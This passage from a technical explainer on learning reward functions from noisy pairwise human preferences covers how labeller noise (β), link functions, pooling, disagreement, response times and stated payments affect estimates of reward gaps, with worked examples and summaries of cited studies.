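The learner's prior, its expectations about the rewards before it sees any labels, raises a similar problem. Suppose the prior makes gaps much above 1 unlikely, and the log-odds for a pair are 5. The implied gap is 0.5 if β is 10, but 5 if β is 1. In the second case the learner will shrink its estimate, and it may shrink some gaps more than others.

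Combining feedback from several sources can distort even the ratios between reward gaps. For example, a careful labeller with β = 10 might compare only A with B, and a careless one with β = 1 only B with C, giving log-odds of 5 and 1.5. A learner that assumes the same β for both will conclude that A's lead over B is more than three times B's lead over C, when it is a third as large. It would then wrongly prefer a 50-50 gamble between A and C to getting B for certain. Having both people label some of the same pairs would fix this, because the ratio of their log-odds on a shared pair is the ratio of their βs.

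*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when a learner assumes the wrong β. A simulated agent moved around a 10-by-10 grid to a goal, and its reward depended on which of four colours it stepped on. The vector of four colour rewards always had a length of 1, so the learner couldn't compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards.

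They simulated three kinds of feedback: comparisons, demonstrations, and decisions about when to stop the agent. One learner always assumed β = 1, a second estimated β from 20 practice answers (five for each of four known reward functions), and a third was given the true value. Each then inferred a new reward function from five answers. When the feedback was very noisy, so that β = 1 was an overestimate, the first learner did significantly worse than the second, which did about as well as the third. When β = 1 was an underestimate, the first learner's policies were hardly any worse, although its estimates of the colour rewards were less accurate.

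The asymmetry comes from how the learner treats mistakes. Suppose a labeller picks C over A, whose true reward is 2 higher. If the learner assumes β = 1, the true rewards give this label a probability of 12%. At an assumed β of 10, the probability is about 2 in a billion, so a single mistake makes the learner almost rule out the true rewards. At an assumed β of 0.1, it is 45%, so each label has little effect on the learner, but it can still recover as more labels arrive. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a low β.

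The clearest figures are for demonstrations rather than comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person who was short-sighted and also paid too much attention to the most intense moments. On a scale where 0 is the best possible policy and 1 is no better than acting at random, average regret was 0.37 when the learner assumed β = 1, 0.11 when it estimated β, and 0.05 when it knew the person's exact biases. But estimating β made little difference when the simulated person was too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen.

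They also ran a study in which seven people each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. The controls were designed to slip, which made demonstrating difficult. Estimating β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request, because a learner that treats both kinds as equally reliable may keep asking for the worse one.

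### When each pair has only one label

Inverting the link requires a win rate, but one label on a pair gives a win rate of either 0% or 100%. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts two uses of the Bradley-Terry model. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, or about 26,000 for each. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each answer appears in just one comparison, so N answers come with only N/2 labels, far too few to estimate a separate reward for every answer.

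The reward model overcomes this by pooling similar pairs. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 different questions, each with one answer about as good as A and another about as good as B. Each pair has one label, and 622 of the labels favour the A-like answer. If the network represents all these pairs in much the same way, it must predict roughly the same gap for all of them. The logistic loss is lowest when the predicted win rate matches the observed 62%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.5. Sun and colleagues prove that the predicted win probabilities approach the true ones as labels accumulate, provided the true reward is a smooth enough function of the network's input features and training comes close enough to the best fit.

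Pooling introduces its own errors, because the log-odds of an average probability generally differ from the average of the log-odds. Suppose half the pairs in a group have a gap of 3 and the other half have no gap. At β = 1, the better answer wins 95% of the time in the first half and either answer wins 50% of the time in the second, for an overall rate of 73%. The network would infer a gap of 0.98 for every pair, although the average gap is 1.5. Even deterministic labels can look noisy after pooling. If A-like answers are better on 62% of the questions and worse on the rest, and the network cannot tell which questions are which, it will again infer a gap of 0.5. That gap reflects how often A-like answers are better and doesn't measure how much better they are.

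Pooling also does not link the reward scales of different prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry likelihood depends only on reward differences within a prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt, and nothing to the answers to another, leaves the fit unchanged, so a reward of 3 may not mean the same thing on both. Comparing answers to different prompts would link the scales. Sun and colleagues argue for collecting such comparisons, though mainly because they expect them to make learning more effective.

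Some recent datasets contain repeated labels, but the number of labels per item varies widely. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) used one dataset with three to five annotators per pair and another in which most pairs had a single labeller. *MER 2026* (2026), a competition on recognising emotions in video, provides 574 older examples labelled by majority vote and 2,096 newer ones labelled by one person each. For *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, at least five language models judged each pair.

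Developers often discard the win rates. The *TaP* procedure combines its judgements into an overall score for each answer but records only which answer scored higher. For *HPSv3* (2025), a model of human taste in images, 9 to 19 people judged each pair in the main dataset, but the model was trained only on pairs with more than 95% confidence. This filtering makes the labels more reliable indicators of which image is preferred, but it removes the close pairs, whose win rates would have been most useful for measuring reward gaps.

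Majority voting increases the inferred reward gaps. If each of three labellers has a 62% chance of preferring A to B, their majority prefers A 68% of the time, and the inferred gap between A and B rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The gap between B and C rises from 1.5 to 2.34. The ratio between the gaps stays close to three to one, so three votes act much like one labeller with a β of about 1.5. With more voters, the labels approach deterministic ones.

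Halpern and colleagues instead keep the share of annotators who prefer each answer. If 70% prefer an answer, the training target for that pair is 0.7. However, they depart from the Bradley-Terry model by treating the split as a disagreement between people with different values, and they train a set of reward functions, about 70% of which should give that answer the higher reward.

Information about the size of reward differences can also come from outside the labels. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) notes that standard RLHF can learn the strength of preferences only by generalising between comparisons. Its method can use response times, since people tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger. It ranks each labeller's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger gaps to the faster ones. Ranking within each labeller avoids treating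 a quick person's weak preferences as strong. In simulations, this matched the standard Bradley-Terry method with 61–83% as much data. One simulation used noise-free labels, so repeated labels could not have provided the size information that the response times did. The response times were also simulated, so the savings with real people could be smaller.

### Why large gaps are hard to measure

Win rates measure large gaps poorly because the sigmoid is almost flat near 0% and 100%. Raising a win rate from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log-odds. Going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, and going from 99% to 99.99% adds 4.6. Cattell and Fullerton noticed the same problem and warned that a single chance variation greatly affects the result when an observer is nearly always right.

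Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show how this can affect a trained model's predictions. In their example, option X beats Z 99% of the time and Y beats Z 98% of the time, but nobody has compared X with Y. The model has to infer that result by subtracting one set of log-odds from the other. Suppose training gets Y against Z exactly right but misses the win rate of X against Z by about 1% in either direction:

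| Learned chance that X beats Z | Log-odds of X over Z | Log-odds of Y over Z | Difference | Implied chance that X beats Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.01% | 3.90 | 3.89 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 99% (correct) | 4.60 | 3.89 | 0.70 | 67% |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 3.89 | 5.32 | 99.5% |

The two faulty models would look almost identical on the training data, yet one treats X and Y as equals and the other almost always favours X, with probability 0.995 by Xu and Kankanhalli's formula (they print 0.96). They prove that any smooth link function of the reward gap that rises from 0 to 1 has the same sensitivity.

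They also looked for the effect in a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which they trained on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on labels without a separate reward model. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the examples comparing them, and the second beat the third at a rate they varied from 0% to 100%. No example compared the first with the third. Comparatively small changes in the data sometimes moved the trained model's preferences from near 0% to near 100%. But not all the jumps occurred where the theory predicted. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the model's existing biases or difficulties in training may explain this.

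One remedy is to measure a large gap in smaller steps. At β = 1, a labeller comparing two answers with a gap of 6 errs only about once in 400 comparisons. Three more answers spaced evenly between them divide this into four gaps of 1.5, and the labeller errs on each about 18% of the time. The learner can estimate these four gaps and add them up. The errors in the estimates also add up, but no estimate depends on a handful of rare mistakes. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest having people rank three or more options at once instead. They find that models of such rankings are less sensitive to extreme probabilities, though the rankings cost more to collect.

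## What the size estimate assumes about the noise

A learner that turns win rates into reward gaps has to assume that a particular curve relates the two, that the labeller is equally reliable on every pair, and that all the labels are based on one reward function. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the estimated gaps can be wrong even with unlimited labels.

### The shape of the curve

Under the sigmoid link, if A beats B 62.2% of the time and B beats C 81.8% of the time, B's lead over C is three times A's lead over B. The same win rates give a ratio of 2.9 under the cumulative normal curve, and 2.6 if the win rate rises in a straight line from 50% as the lead grows.

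The curves differ more when one pair is very lopsided. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 99.9% of the time, the estimates are as follows.

| Link | A's lead over B | B's lead over C | Ratio | B's position between C and A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.41 | 6.91 | 17.0 | 94.5% |
| Cumulative normal | 0.25 | 3.09 | 12.2 | 92.4% |

An agent choosing between B for certain and a gamble with a 93% chance of A and a 7% chance of C would take B under the first link and the gamble under the second.

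Comparing A with C can show which curve is right, because the two smaller gaps must add up to the larger one. But with the original win rates of 62.2% and 81.8%, the sigmoid predicts that A beats C 88.1% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 88.8%. Telling these apart would take about 7,000 comparisons of A with C, even if the other two win rates were known exactly.

### Training without a known curve

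One alternative is to learn the curve along with the policy. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes only that a larger reward gap never lowers the win rate and that the same curve applies to every pair. The method rearranges the formula for the best policy under a penalty of strength τ to give

r(A) − r(B) = τ × [ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))],

where π is the trained policy and π₀ is the starting one. Any candidate policy therefore implies a reward gap for every pair, measured in units of τ. One version of the method searches for the policy and the rising curve that together make the labels most probable. Another estimates the curve from the share of wins among pairs with similar implied gaps.

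Even if the curve is unknown, the data can determine more than the order of the gaps, because the gaps among three answers must add up, and stretching them usually breaks this. For example, squaring gaps of 0.5, 1.5 and 2 gives 0.25, 2.25 and 4, which are in the same order, but the first two no longer sum to the third. Kallus proves that if the data contain a rich enough variety of comparisons among three or more answers, they determine all the gaps up to a single constant that multiplies every gap.

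If A beats B exactly as often as B beats a fourth answer, D, then the two gaps are equal whatever the curve, and the gap between A and D is twice as large. The win rate of A over D then gives the height of the curve at double the original gap. A learner can build up the curve from many such cases, but three answers are far too few.

This approach cannot determine the scale of the rewards, because a change in scale can be offset by a change in the curve. A developer therefore cannot use the fitted rewards to choose τ. Kallus instead limits how far the policy may move from its starting point and rescales the rewards until the policy reaches that limit. The guarantees also require that the model can represent the best policy.

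*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) never estimates a reward gap. Its algorithm changes the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction and generates batches of runs from the old and new policies. For each of several pairs of batches, one from each policy, a labeller picks the batch with the higher average return. If the new policy wins most of these votes, the algorithm moves the parameters in that direction, and otherwise it moves them in the opposite direction. A result of 51 votes to 49 leads to the same step as 99 to 1.

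The curve can be unknown as long as it is smooth, symmetric and always rising, with a positive slope at zero. The cardinal information comes from the averages the labeller compares. Suppose the old policy always returns 3, while the new one returns 10 in 40% of runs and 0 in the rest, averaging 4. A labeller with β = 1 who compares single runs prefers the old policy 57% of the time, so a majority vote would usually pick the worse policy. If the labeller instead compares average returns over batches of 100 runs, they prefer the new policy about 72% of the time.

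Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to judge the average of a large batch accurately. They also guarantee only a policy that small changes would not improve much, which may not be the best policy overall.

### Close pairs and confusing pairs

Labellers can split almost evenly because two answers are about equally good, or because an important difference is hard to notice. A fluent answer with a subtle factual error may be far worse than its rival and still win nearly half the time. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by allowing the labeller's reliability to vary from pair to pair:

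log-odds of A over B = η + βΔ.

Here β depends on how much attention the labeller gives to each pair. The default η is the labeller's tendency to favour one option for reasons unrelated to reward, such as a familiar format or its position on the screen. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which η is zero and β is the same for every pair.

If A beats B 62% of the time, the log-odds are 0.5, and very different situations could explain them.

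| Situation | Reward gap Δ | β | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but this is hard to see | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The answers are equally good, but A looks better | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B is better, but A looks better | −1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Xing proves that the same ambiguity affects whole datasets. For any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces every win rate exactly. Ruling out defaults makes it possible to recover only the order of the rewards. For example, rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0 at β = 1 produce the same win rates as rewards of 2, 0.1 and 0 if β is 0.26 for A against B, 15 for B against C, and 1 for A against C. When β can vary freely between pairs, the noise provides no information about the size of the gaps between rewards, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not help.

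Uneven attention usually stops the log-odds from adding up, so checking whether they do can sometimes reveal it. But in the example just given, the log-odds still add up, so passing this check does not prove that attention was even. When they do not add up, the standard loss still produces a reward function, which may rank the answers wrongly.

Xing gives an example with three answers, X, Y and Z, whose rewards are 2, 1 and 0. In one version, X beats each of the others 52.5% of the time, and Y beats Z 62.2% of the time, because labellers notice the difference between Y and Z more easily. The majority prefers the answer with the higher reward in every pair. But if the dataset contains each pair equally often, the fitted rewards are about 0.27 for X, 0.33 for Y and 0 for Z. Y ranks first because it beats Z by a wider margin than X does. If X and Y were compared three times as often as the other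 pairs, X would rank first, so the ranking depends partly on which pairs the developer chose to label.

Xing looked for this kind of mismatch in votes from Chatbot Arena. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of their total squared size, compared with 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). This mismatch had little effect on the quality of the fit, and it became weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). Xing notes that pooling different voters and prompts could also produce it. A link other than the sigmoid could too, because log-odds add up exactly only under the sigmoid.

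A perception experiment gives more direct evidence that reliability varies. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, and the experimenters knew the true gap each time. Xing's estimates of β ranged from 0.45 for the least reliable person to 2.70 for the most reliable. People also tended to choose the bar they looked at for longer. An extra second of looking was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing that bar, nearly as much as a full step in the true gap. However, people may also look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it.

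### People who disagree

A win rate of 62% can also arise without any mistakes, if 62% of people always prefer A and 38% always prefer B. The fitted gap of 0.5 then reflects how many people are on each side, not how much they care. If A's supporters prefer A by 1 and B's supporters prefer B by 10, B's average reward is 3.18 higher. Swapping those strengths would make A's average 5.82 higher without changing the labels.

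Disagreement does not always cause this problem, because the random utility model works the same way whether its errors are one person's lapses or differences between people. If individual gaps follow a logistic distribution around the average, with the same spread for every pair, the win rate still gives the average gap. Two firmly opposed groups do not fit this distribution, and the spread is probably wider for a political question than for a spelling correction.

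Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a mixture of people who each follow the Bradley-Terry model does not in general follow it as a group. In one of their examples, three equally large groups give these rewards to summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
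| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but at β = 1 it beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so a fitted reward function ranks it first. This result depends on how noisy each person's labels are. With deterministic labels, the medium summary wins 66.7% of the time, because two of the three groups prefer it in each comparison. At β = 0.1 it wins only 49.2% of the time, and the fitted reward function correctly ranks it last.

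The sigmoid is nearly straight when β is small, so averaging people's choice probabilities is almost the same as averaging their reward gaps. As β grows, the probabilities approach 0 and 1, so a strong preference counts no more than a weak one. More reliable labellers can therefore make the group's reward function less accurate.

The result also depends on which comparisons are collected. With enough data, standard training ranks answers by how often they would beat a randomly drawn alternative, a measure called the Borda count. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, three answers have average rewards of 4, 4.5 and 5. Raising the lowest-reward answer's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% moves the 4.5 answer ahead of the 5 answer.

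Average reward cannot be recovered from any number of anonymous comparisons. Knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person allows an approximate correction. If every type of person labels every comparison, training directly on the labels can find the best policy, but Shirali and colleagues prove that this requires discarding the comparisons on which the types disagree. Training a separate reward model for each type avoids discarding data but takes more resources. It also requires an assumption about β, because a careful person's labels look the same as those of someone with stronger preferences.

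### The Rasch paradox

The noise is hard to interpret, but the size estimate depends on it. A perfect labeller would always choose the better option, so every win rate would be 0 or 1 and could not be converted into a finite gap. Psychologists have long debated a similar difficulty with the Rasch model of test results, in which the probability that a person answers a question correctly is σ(ability − difficulty). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a person and a question in place of the two options.

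Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, imagines a test with every source of error removed. People would answer a question correctly whenever their ability was at least equal to its difficulty, so the results would show only the order of people and questions. Removing the error would make the measurement less informative, whereas in science better observation usually makes it more informative. Michell compares this to seeing planets around a star through a haze. If the planets vanish when the haze clears, an astronomer should suspect that they were never there.

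An earlier reply, *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (Michell, 2004), traces the problem to the assumed shape of the errors. All the quantitative information in item response models comes from this assumption, and the shape of the errors is what researchers know least about. If abilities can be ordered but the differences between them have no size, the model will still produce sizes for those differences.

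Michell wrote the 2004 paper in response to Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), who argued that probabilistic models are a reasonable way to deal with measurement error and that no scientific hypothesis can be tested in isolation. Michell answered that some predictions depend specifically on whether an attribute has sizes. These predictions concern the order of the probabilities, so testing them does not require knowing the curve. For preference labels, one such prediction is that if A beats B at least as often as D beats E, and B beats C at least as often as E beats F, then A beats C at least as often as D beats F. This follows for any rising link because the gaps are additive. Michell considers such tests second best because they still rely on the pattern of errors to detect sizes, and would prefer a psychological theory that explains what the sizes are.

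Other psychometricians accepted part of the criticism. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) concedes that a good fit does not automatically establish this kind of measurement, but maintains that the Rasch model could do so in principle. *Measurement and Mind* is more sceptical, arguing that equal intervals on the model's scale do not imply equal intervals in the attribute. It cites a study of reading ability in which the order tests succeeded only under specific conditions. Michell has continued to argue that the paradox is genuine, most directly against the psychometrician Klaas Sijtsma in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics* (2014).

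The loss of information does not by itself show that the sizes were never real. A sensor that detects only whether a room is above 20°C will always read "above" in a room at 20.5°C. If an engineer adds normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1°C, the sensor will read "above" 69% of the time, and the engineer can use this percentage to calculate that the room is at 20.5°C. Without the error, the engineer could no longer make this estimate, but the room would still be at 20.5°C. The method works because the engineer knows the distribution of the error and can check the result with an ordinary thermometer.

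Choices between gambles can measure reward without relying on noise. Even a noise-free labeller's choices between B and gambles over A and C can show that B is 75% of the way from C to A. If win rates from a noisier version of the task give a similar figure, that supports the link's assumption about how the labeller's mistakes depend on reward. If the two figures disagree, the one from the gambles is better for an agent that has to average over outcomes, provided the labeller follows the expected-reward rule.

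There are good reasons to expect some disagreement. Whitfill and Slocum point out that people would nearly always choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and accurate health information over dangerously wrong advice. The two win rates would be almost identical even though the second improvement matters far more, because in such cases the win rate reflects how easy a difference is to see.

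### Response times

The time a person takes to choose gives information about the strength of a preference that does not depend on the link. It can also help show which option the person prefers, which choices alone do not reveal without some assumption about the noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows why. Suppose a person's view of A and B fluctuates, so that A seems better by 1 on 62% of occasions and B seems better by 10 on the rest. The person usually picks A, although B is better by 3.18 on average.

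People tend to decide faster when the difference seems larger, so this person would pick B quickly and A slowly. Let p be the share of choices that go to A, with p above one half. Let F_A(t) be the fraction of A choices made within time t, and F_B(t) the same fraction for B. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A is at least as good as B on average if

F_B(t) ≤ p/(1 − p) × F_A(t) for every t.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p shows why. The condition then requires that, within any time limit, choices of A are at least as common as choices of B. Since speed indicates the size of the perceived gap, A must seem better by any given amount at least as often as B does. In the example, suppose the person takes one second to pick B and three seconds to pick A. After two seconds, F_B is 1 and F_A is 0, so the condition fails and the learner cannot conclude that A is better. If both choices took equally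 long, the condition would hold.

Response times can also rank gaps by size if the fluctuations are symmetric around the average gap, v. The person picks B when the perceived gap is below 0, which happens with probability 1 − p. By symmetry, the perceived gap is above 2v with the same probability. So among the choices of A, the fastest fraction (1 − p)/p are those with a perceived gap above 2v, and the slowest of these corresponds to a perceived gap of 2v.

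The method compares one response time from each pair. For A over B, with a win rate of 62%, it uses the 61st percentile of the times taken to choose A. For A over C, with a win rate of 88%, it uses the 14th percentile. If the time for A over C is shorter, A's lead over C is larger than its lead over B, so B must be better than C even if nobody has compared them. Average or median times are not a reliable substitute for these percentiles. The method requires repeated choices on each pair, and it requires perceived gap and choice speed to be related in the same way throughout.

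The experiment with tilted bars supports the basic idea. The average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds when the gap between them was largest. Xing calculated that a single response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap, compared with 0.0001 bits for a single label.

Response times have been less useful when people compare text. Kaufmann and colleagues tested their ranking method on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models, and got poor results when they used the real response times. They suggest that the task may be the reason, because workers also had to rate the strength of their preferences and justify them, which added to the recorded times.

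Ranking comparisons by how strongly four annotators agreed raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3 percentage points over the standard method. Using workers' own descriptions of their preferences as "slight" or "clear" raised it by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Agreement is still a win rate across people, though, so ranking by it can treat disagreement between people as weak preference.

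### Asking how much better

Whitfill and Slocum measured preference strength on a finer scale by asking labellers to state payments. They did this because of their theorem on the limits of ordinal labels. The proof considers two models, the first better on one prompt and the second better on another. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They therefore provide identical labels, so any training method must give both the same model, which is wrong for one of them.

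The theorem applies to labels that record only which answer is better. It might not apply to noisy labels if their win rates revealed the size of each improvement, so the case for asking about payment also depends on weaknesses in the link between win rates and size. Whitfill and Slocum offer two pieces of evidence against the Bradley-Terry model of that link, but neither is decisive. First, the payments in their dataset were more tightly clustered than a logistic distribution. However, the model's assumption is about the errors on each pair, not how reward gaps are distributed across pairs. Second, training on payments gave 56% less squared error in predicting new payments than training on ordinary labels did. Some of this advantage may come from training and testing on the same scale.

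The training method itself is simple. For each pair, the model adjusts its implied reward gap to match the stated payment w by minimising

(r̂(better) − r̂(worse) − w)².

If one improvement is worth five times as much as another, the target gap is five times as large. Whitfill and Slocum applied this idea to direct preference optimisation and compared the result with the standard version. In a small test, labellers judged two models that differed on only three prompts. Whitfill and Slocum checked whether each method could identify the model the labellers preferred overall from their feedback on the separate prompts. In a larger test, they trained a language model on the full set of payments.

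| Measure | Ordinary labels | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Small test: picked the preferred model (401 cases) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Small test: cases where the methods disagreed (48 cases) | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Larger test: favoured the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Larger test: same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Larger test: same, differences in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Larger test: wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

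The small test is the most convincing because it compares each method's choice with what labellers wanted overall. In the larger test, using payments hardly changed how often the model favoured the better answer, but the model got more of the important pairs right and fewer of those that differed in style. A third experiment replaced human labellers with a reward model. Training on its exact reward gaps produced 50% more reward than training on its choices, but real labellers could not supply such precise gaps.

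Using payments also requires assumptions. The labellers never had to spend the money, and the method treats each extra dollar as equally valuable. To make five labellers comparable, Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each person's payments by the standard deviation of those payments. This removes differences in how people use money, but also any real difference in how much they care. Someone who thinks most improvements are trivial has as much influence as someone who thinks they are important.

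## How much one label tells at different noise levels

A label on A and B gives evidence about which answer is better and by how much. Less noise always helps to identify the better answer, but there is a best amount of noise for measuring the gap between the two, and it depends on the size of that gap.

### Which answer is better

Suppose the learner knows that the rewards of A and B differ by 0.5, but not which is higher. One label for A from a labeller with β = 1 raises the probability that A is better from 50% to 62%. The same label raises it to 99.3% if β = 10, and to 100% if the labeller is deterministic. At β = 1, the learner would need a majority vote of about 45 labels to be right 95% of the time.

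A more reliable labeller is never worse for this purpose, because the learner could always imitate a less reliable one by reversing some labels at random. For example, reversing 38% of the labels from the β = 10 labeller would make them right only 62% of the time. This doesn't work for the second question, because the mistakes that reveal the size of a gap are more common on close pairs than on distant ones, and the learner can't imitate that pattern without already knowing the gaps.

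### How much better it is

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown number. Here the unknown number is the gap Δ, and the learner knows β. Write p = σ(βΔ) for the probability that the labeller picks the better option. If the labeller picks the better option, the log-probability of the label changes with Δ at a rate of β(1 − p). If the labeller picks the worse one, the rate is −βp. The Fisher information of one label is the average of the squared rate:

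I(Δ) = p × β²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × β²p² = β²p(1 − p) = β²σ(βΔ)(1 − σ(βΔ)).

With n independent labels on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n × I(Δ)).

The information in one label approaches zero when β is very small or very large. As β approaches 0, p(1 − p) approaches a quarter, but β² approaches 0. As β grows, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly like e^(−βΔ), much faster than β² grows. Suppose a learner is trying to tell a gap of 0.5 from a gap of 0.6. The win rates for the two gaps are 51.2% and 51.5% at β = 0.1, and 99.995% and 99.9994% at β = 20. Both differences are hard to detect. At β = 4.8, the win rates are 92% and 95%, which are easier to tell apart.

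For a fixed gap, the information peaks where its derivative with respect to β is zero, which gives

βΔ × tanh(βΔ/2) = 2.

The solution is βΔ ≈ 2.4, where the labeler picks the better option about 92% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the gap takes 100/((βΔ)² × p(1 − p)) labels.

| βΔ | Better option wins | Labels needed | Average number of mistakes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1,700 | 640 |
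| 1 | 73% | 510 | 140 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 230 | 19 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 600 | 4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 1 |

The last figure is optimistic, because the standard error formula assumes a fair number of mistakes. About 37% of samples of 22,000 labels would contain no mistakes, which would make the estimated gap infinite.

### No β suits every pair

The best value of βΔ is always 2.4, so the best β depends on the gap Δ. It is 4.8 for A against B, where Δ = 0.5, and 1.2 for A against C, where Δ = 2, so a labeller with the best β for one pair is a poor choice for the other.

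| β | Labels needed for A–B | Labels needed for A–C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,700 | 240 |
| 1.2 | 1,200 | 230 |
| 2 | 510 | 350 |
| 4.8 | 230 | 16,000 |
| 10 | 600 | 120 million |

A β that is too high increases the number of labels needed more than one that is too low. A labeller with a quarter of the ideal β for A–B needs about five times as many labels as the ideal labeller, while one with four times the ideal β for A–C needs about 70 times as many. If a single labeller has to measure both gaps, a β of about 2 is a reasonable compromise.

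### Choosing which labeller to ask

If noisy labels sometimes reveal more, a learner with several labellers shouldn't always ask the most reliable one. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) tested this in simulation. The learner had to work out how to rate restaurants. The reward was a weighted sum of three features: cleanliness and spiciness, each between 1 and 10, and whether the restaurant catered for vegans. Each weight was between −10 and 10.

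The Bayesian learner started by assigning equal probability to every combination of weights on a grid. After each label, it multiplied each combination's probability by the probability of the label given those weights, then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1.

The simulation had 21 labellers, with values of β evenly spaced from 0 to 4, and the learner was given these values. At each of 100 steps, the simulation drew two restaurants at random. For each labeller, the learner calculated how each possible answer would update its beliefs and how large its error would then be on average. It selected the labeller whose answer would leave it with the lowest expected error. One version measured error by the squared distance between the learner's beliefs and the true weights. The other used log loss, which is high when the learner gives the true weights a low probability. Barnett and colleagues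 ran the experiment 100 times, with new true weights each time, and used the same pairs of restaurants for every method.

Choosing labellers this way worked better than always asking the most reliable one, always asking the one with β = 1, or picking one at random. Barnett and colleagues show the gain in graphs and describe it as clear, but they don't quantify it. Each version of the learner did best on the error measure it was designed to reduce.

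The most informative β fell as learning proceeded. At first the learner often couldn't predict which restaurant was better, and a reliable labeller's answer ruled out many combinations of weights. Later it could usually predict the order but still had to estimate the size of the gap, so mistakes became more useful. For the same reason, Barnett and colleagues warn against choosing labellers by how much of the learner's probability their answers eliminate. Researchers commonly use this rule to choose questions, but it favours a high β even when the answers improve the estimate less.

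The chosen numbers probably made the most reliable labeller look worse than it would in practice. If two restaurants differ by 3 points in cleanliness and the weight on cleanliness is 5, that feature alone creates a gap of 15. A labeller with β = 4 would almost never misjudge this pair, and the best β for measuring the gap would be only 0.16. The gain might be much smaller in a group where even the best labeller regularly makes mistakes.

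The simulation's assumptions also made learning much easier. Every labeller followed the sigmoid exactly, with a constant β that the learner knew, and all of them shared one reward function. Real labellers may not meet these conditions. Knox and colleagues accept that structured noise provides information, but they call an algorithm's dependence on noise of this particular shape "an undesirable crutch".

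*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to a program that must also decide when to ask. The program recommends conferences to a student and can use a turn to ask a professor which type of paper is more relevant. In one example, the first conference publishes 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, and the second publishes 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers. Benchmark papers are worth 5 and theory papers 1. If application papers are worth 8, the first conference is better, by 6.6 to 5.6. If they are worth 6, the second is better, by 5.2 to 5.0. The three types rank in the same order in both cases, so choosing the better conference depends on how far apart their values are.

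Freedman and colleagues point out that a professor with β = 0.01 can therefore be more informative than one with β = 50, whose answers are almost noise-free. This is true in principle, but answers at β = 0.01 are too noisy to be of much use. The noisy professor would prefer application papers to benchmark papers 50.75% of the time if application papers are worth 8, and 50.25% of the time if they are worth 6. Telling these rates apart takes about 40,000 answers, but each simulated run lasted only 1,000 steps. The program learned the rewards more accurately than versions that asked a random professor or only the noisy one. This advantage probably came from access to the reliable professor, so it is not good evidence that noise helps.

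### What noise adds when the options vary

Part of the gain in the restaurant experiment may have little practical value. The learner cannot infer the overall scale of the weights from noise-free answers. The evaluation penalized errors in the scale, even though the scale doesn't affect which restaurant is best.

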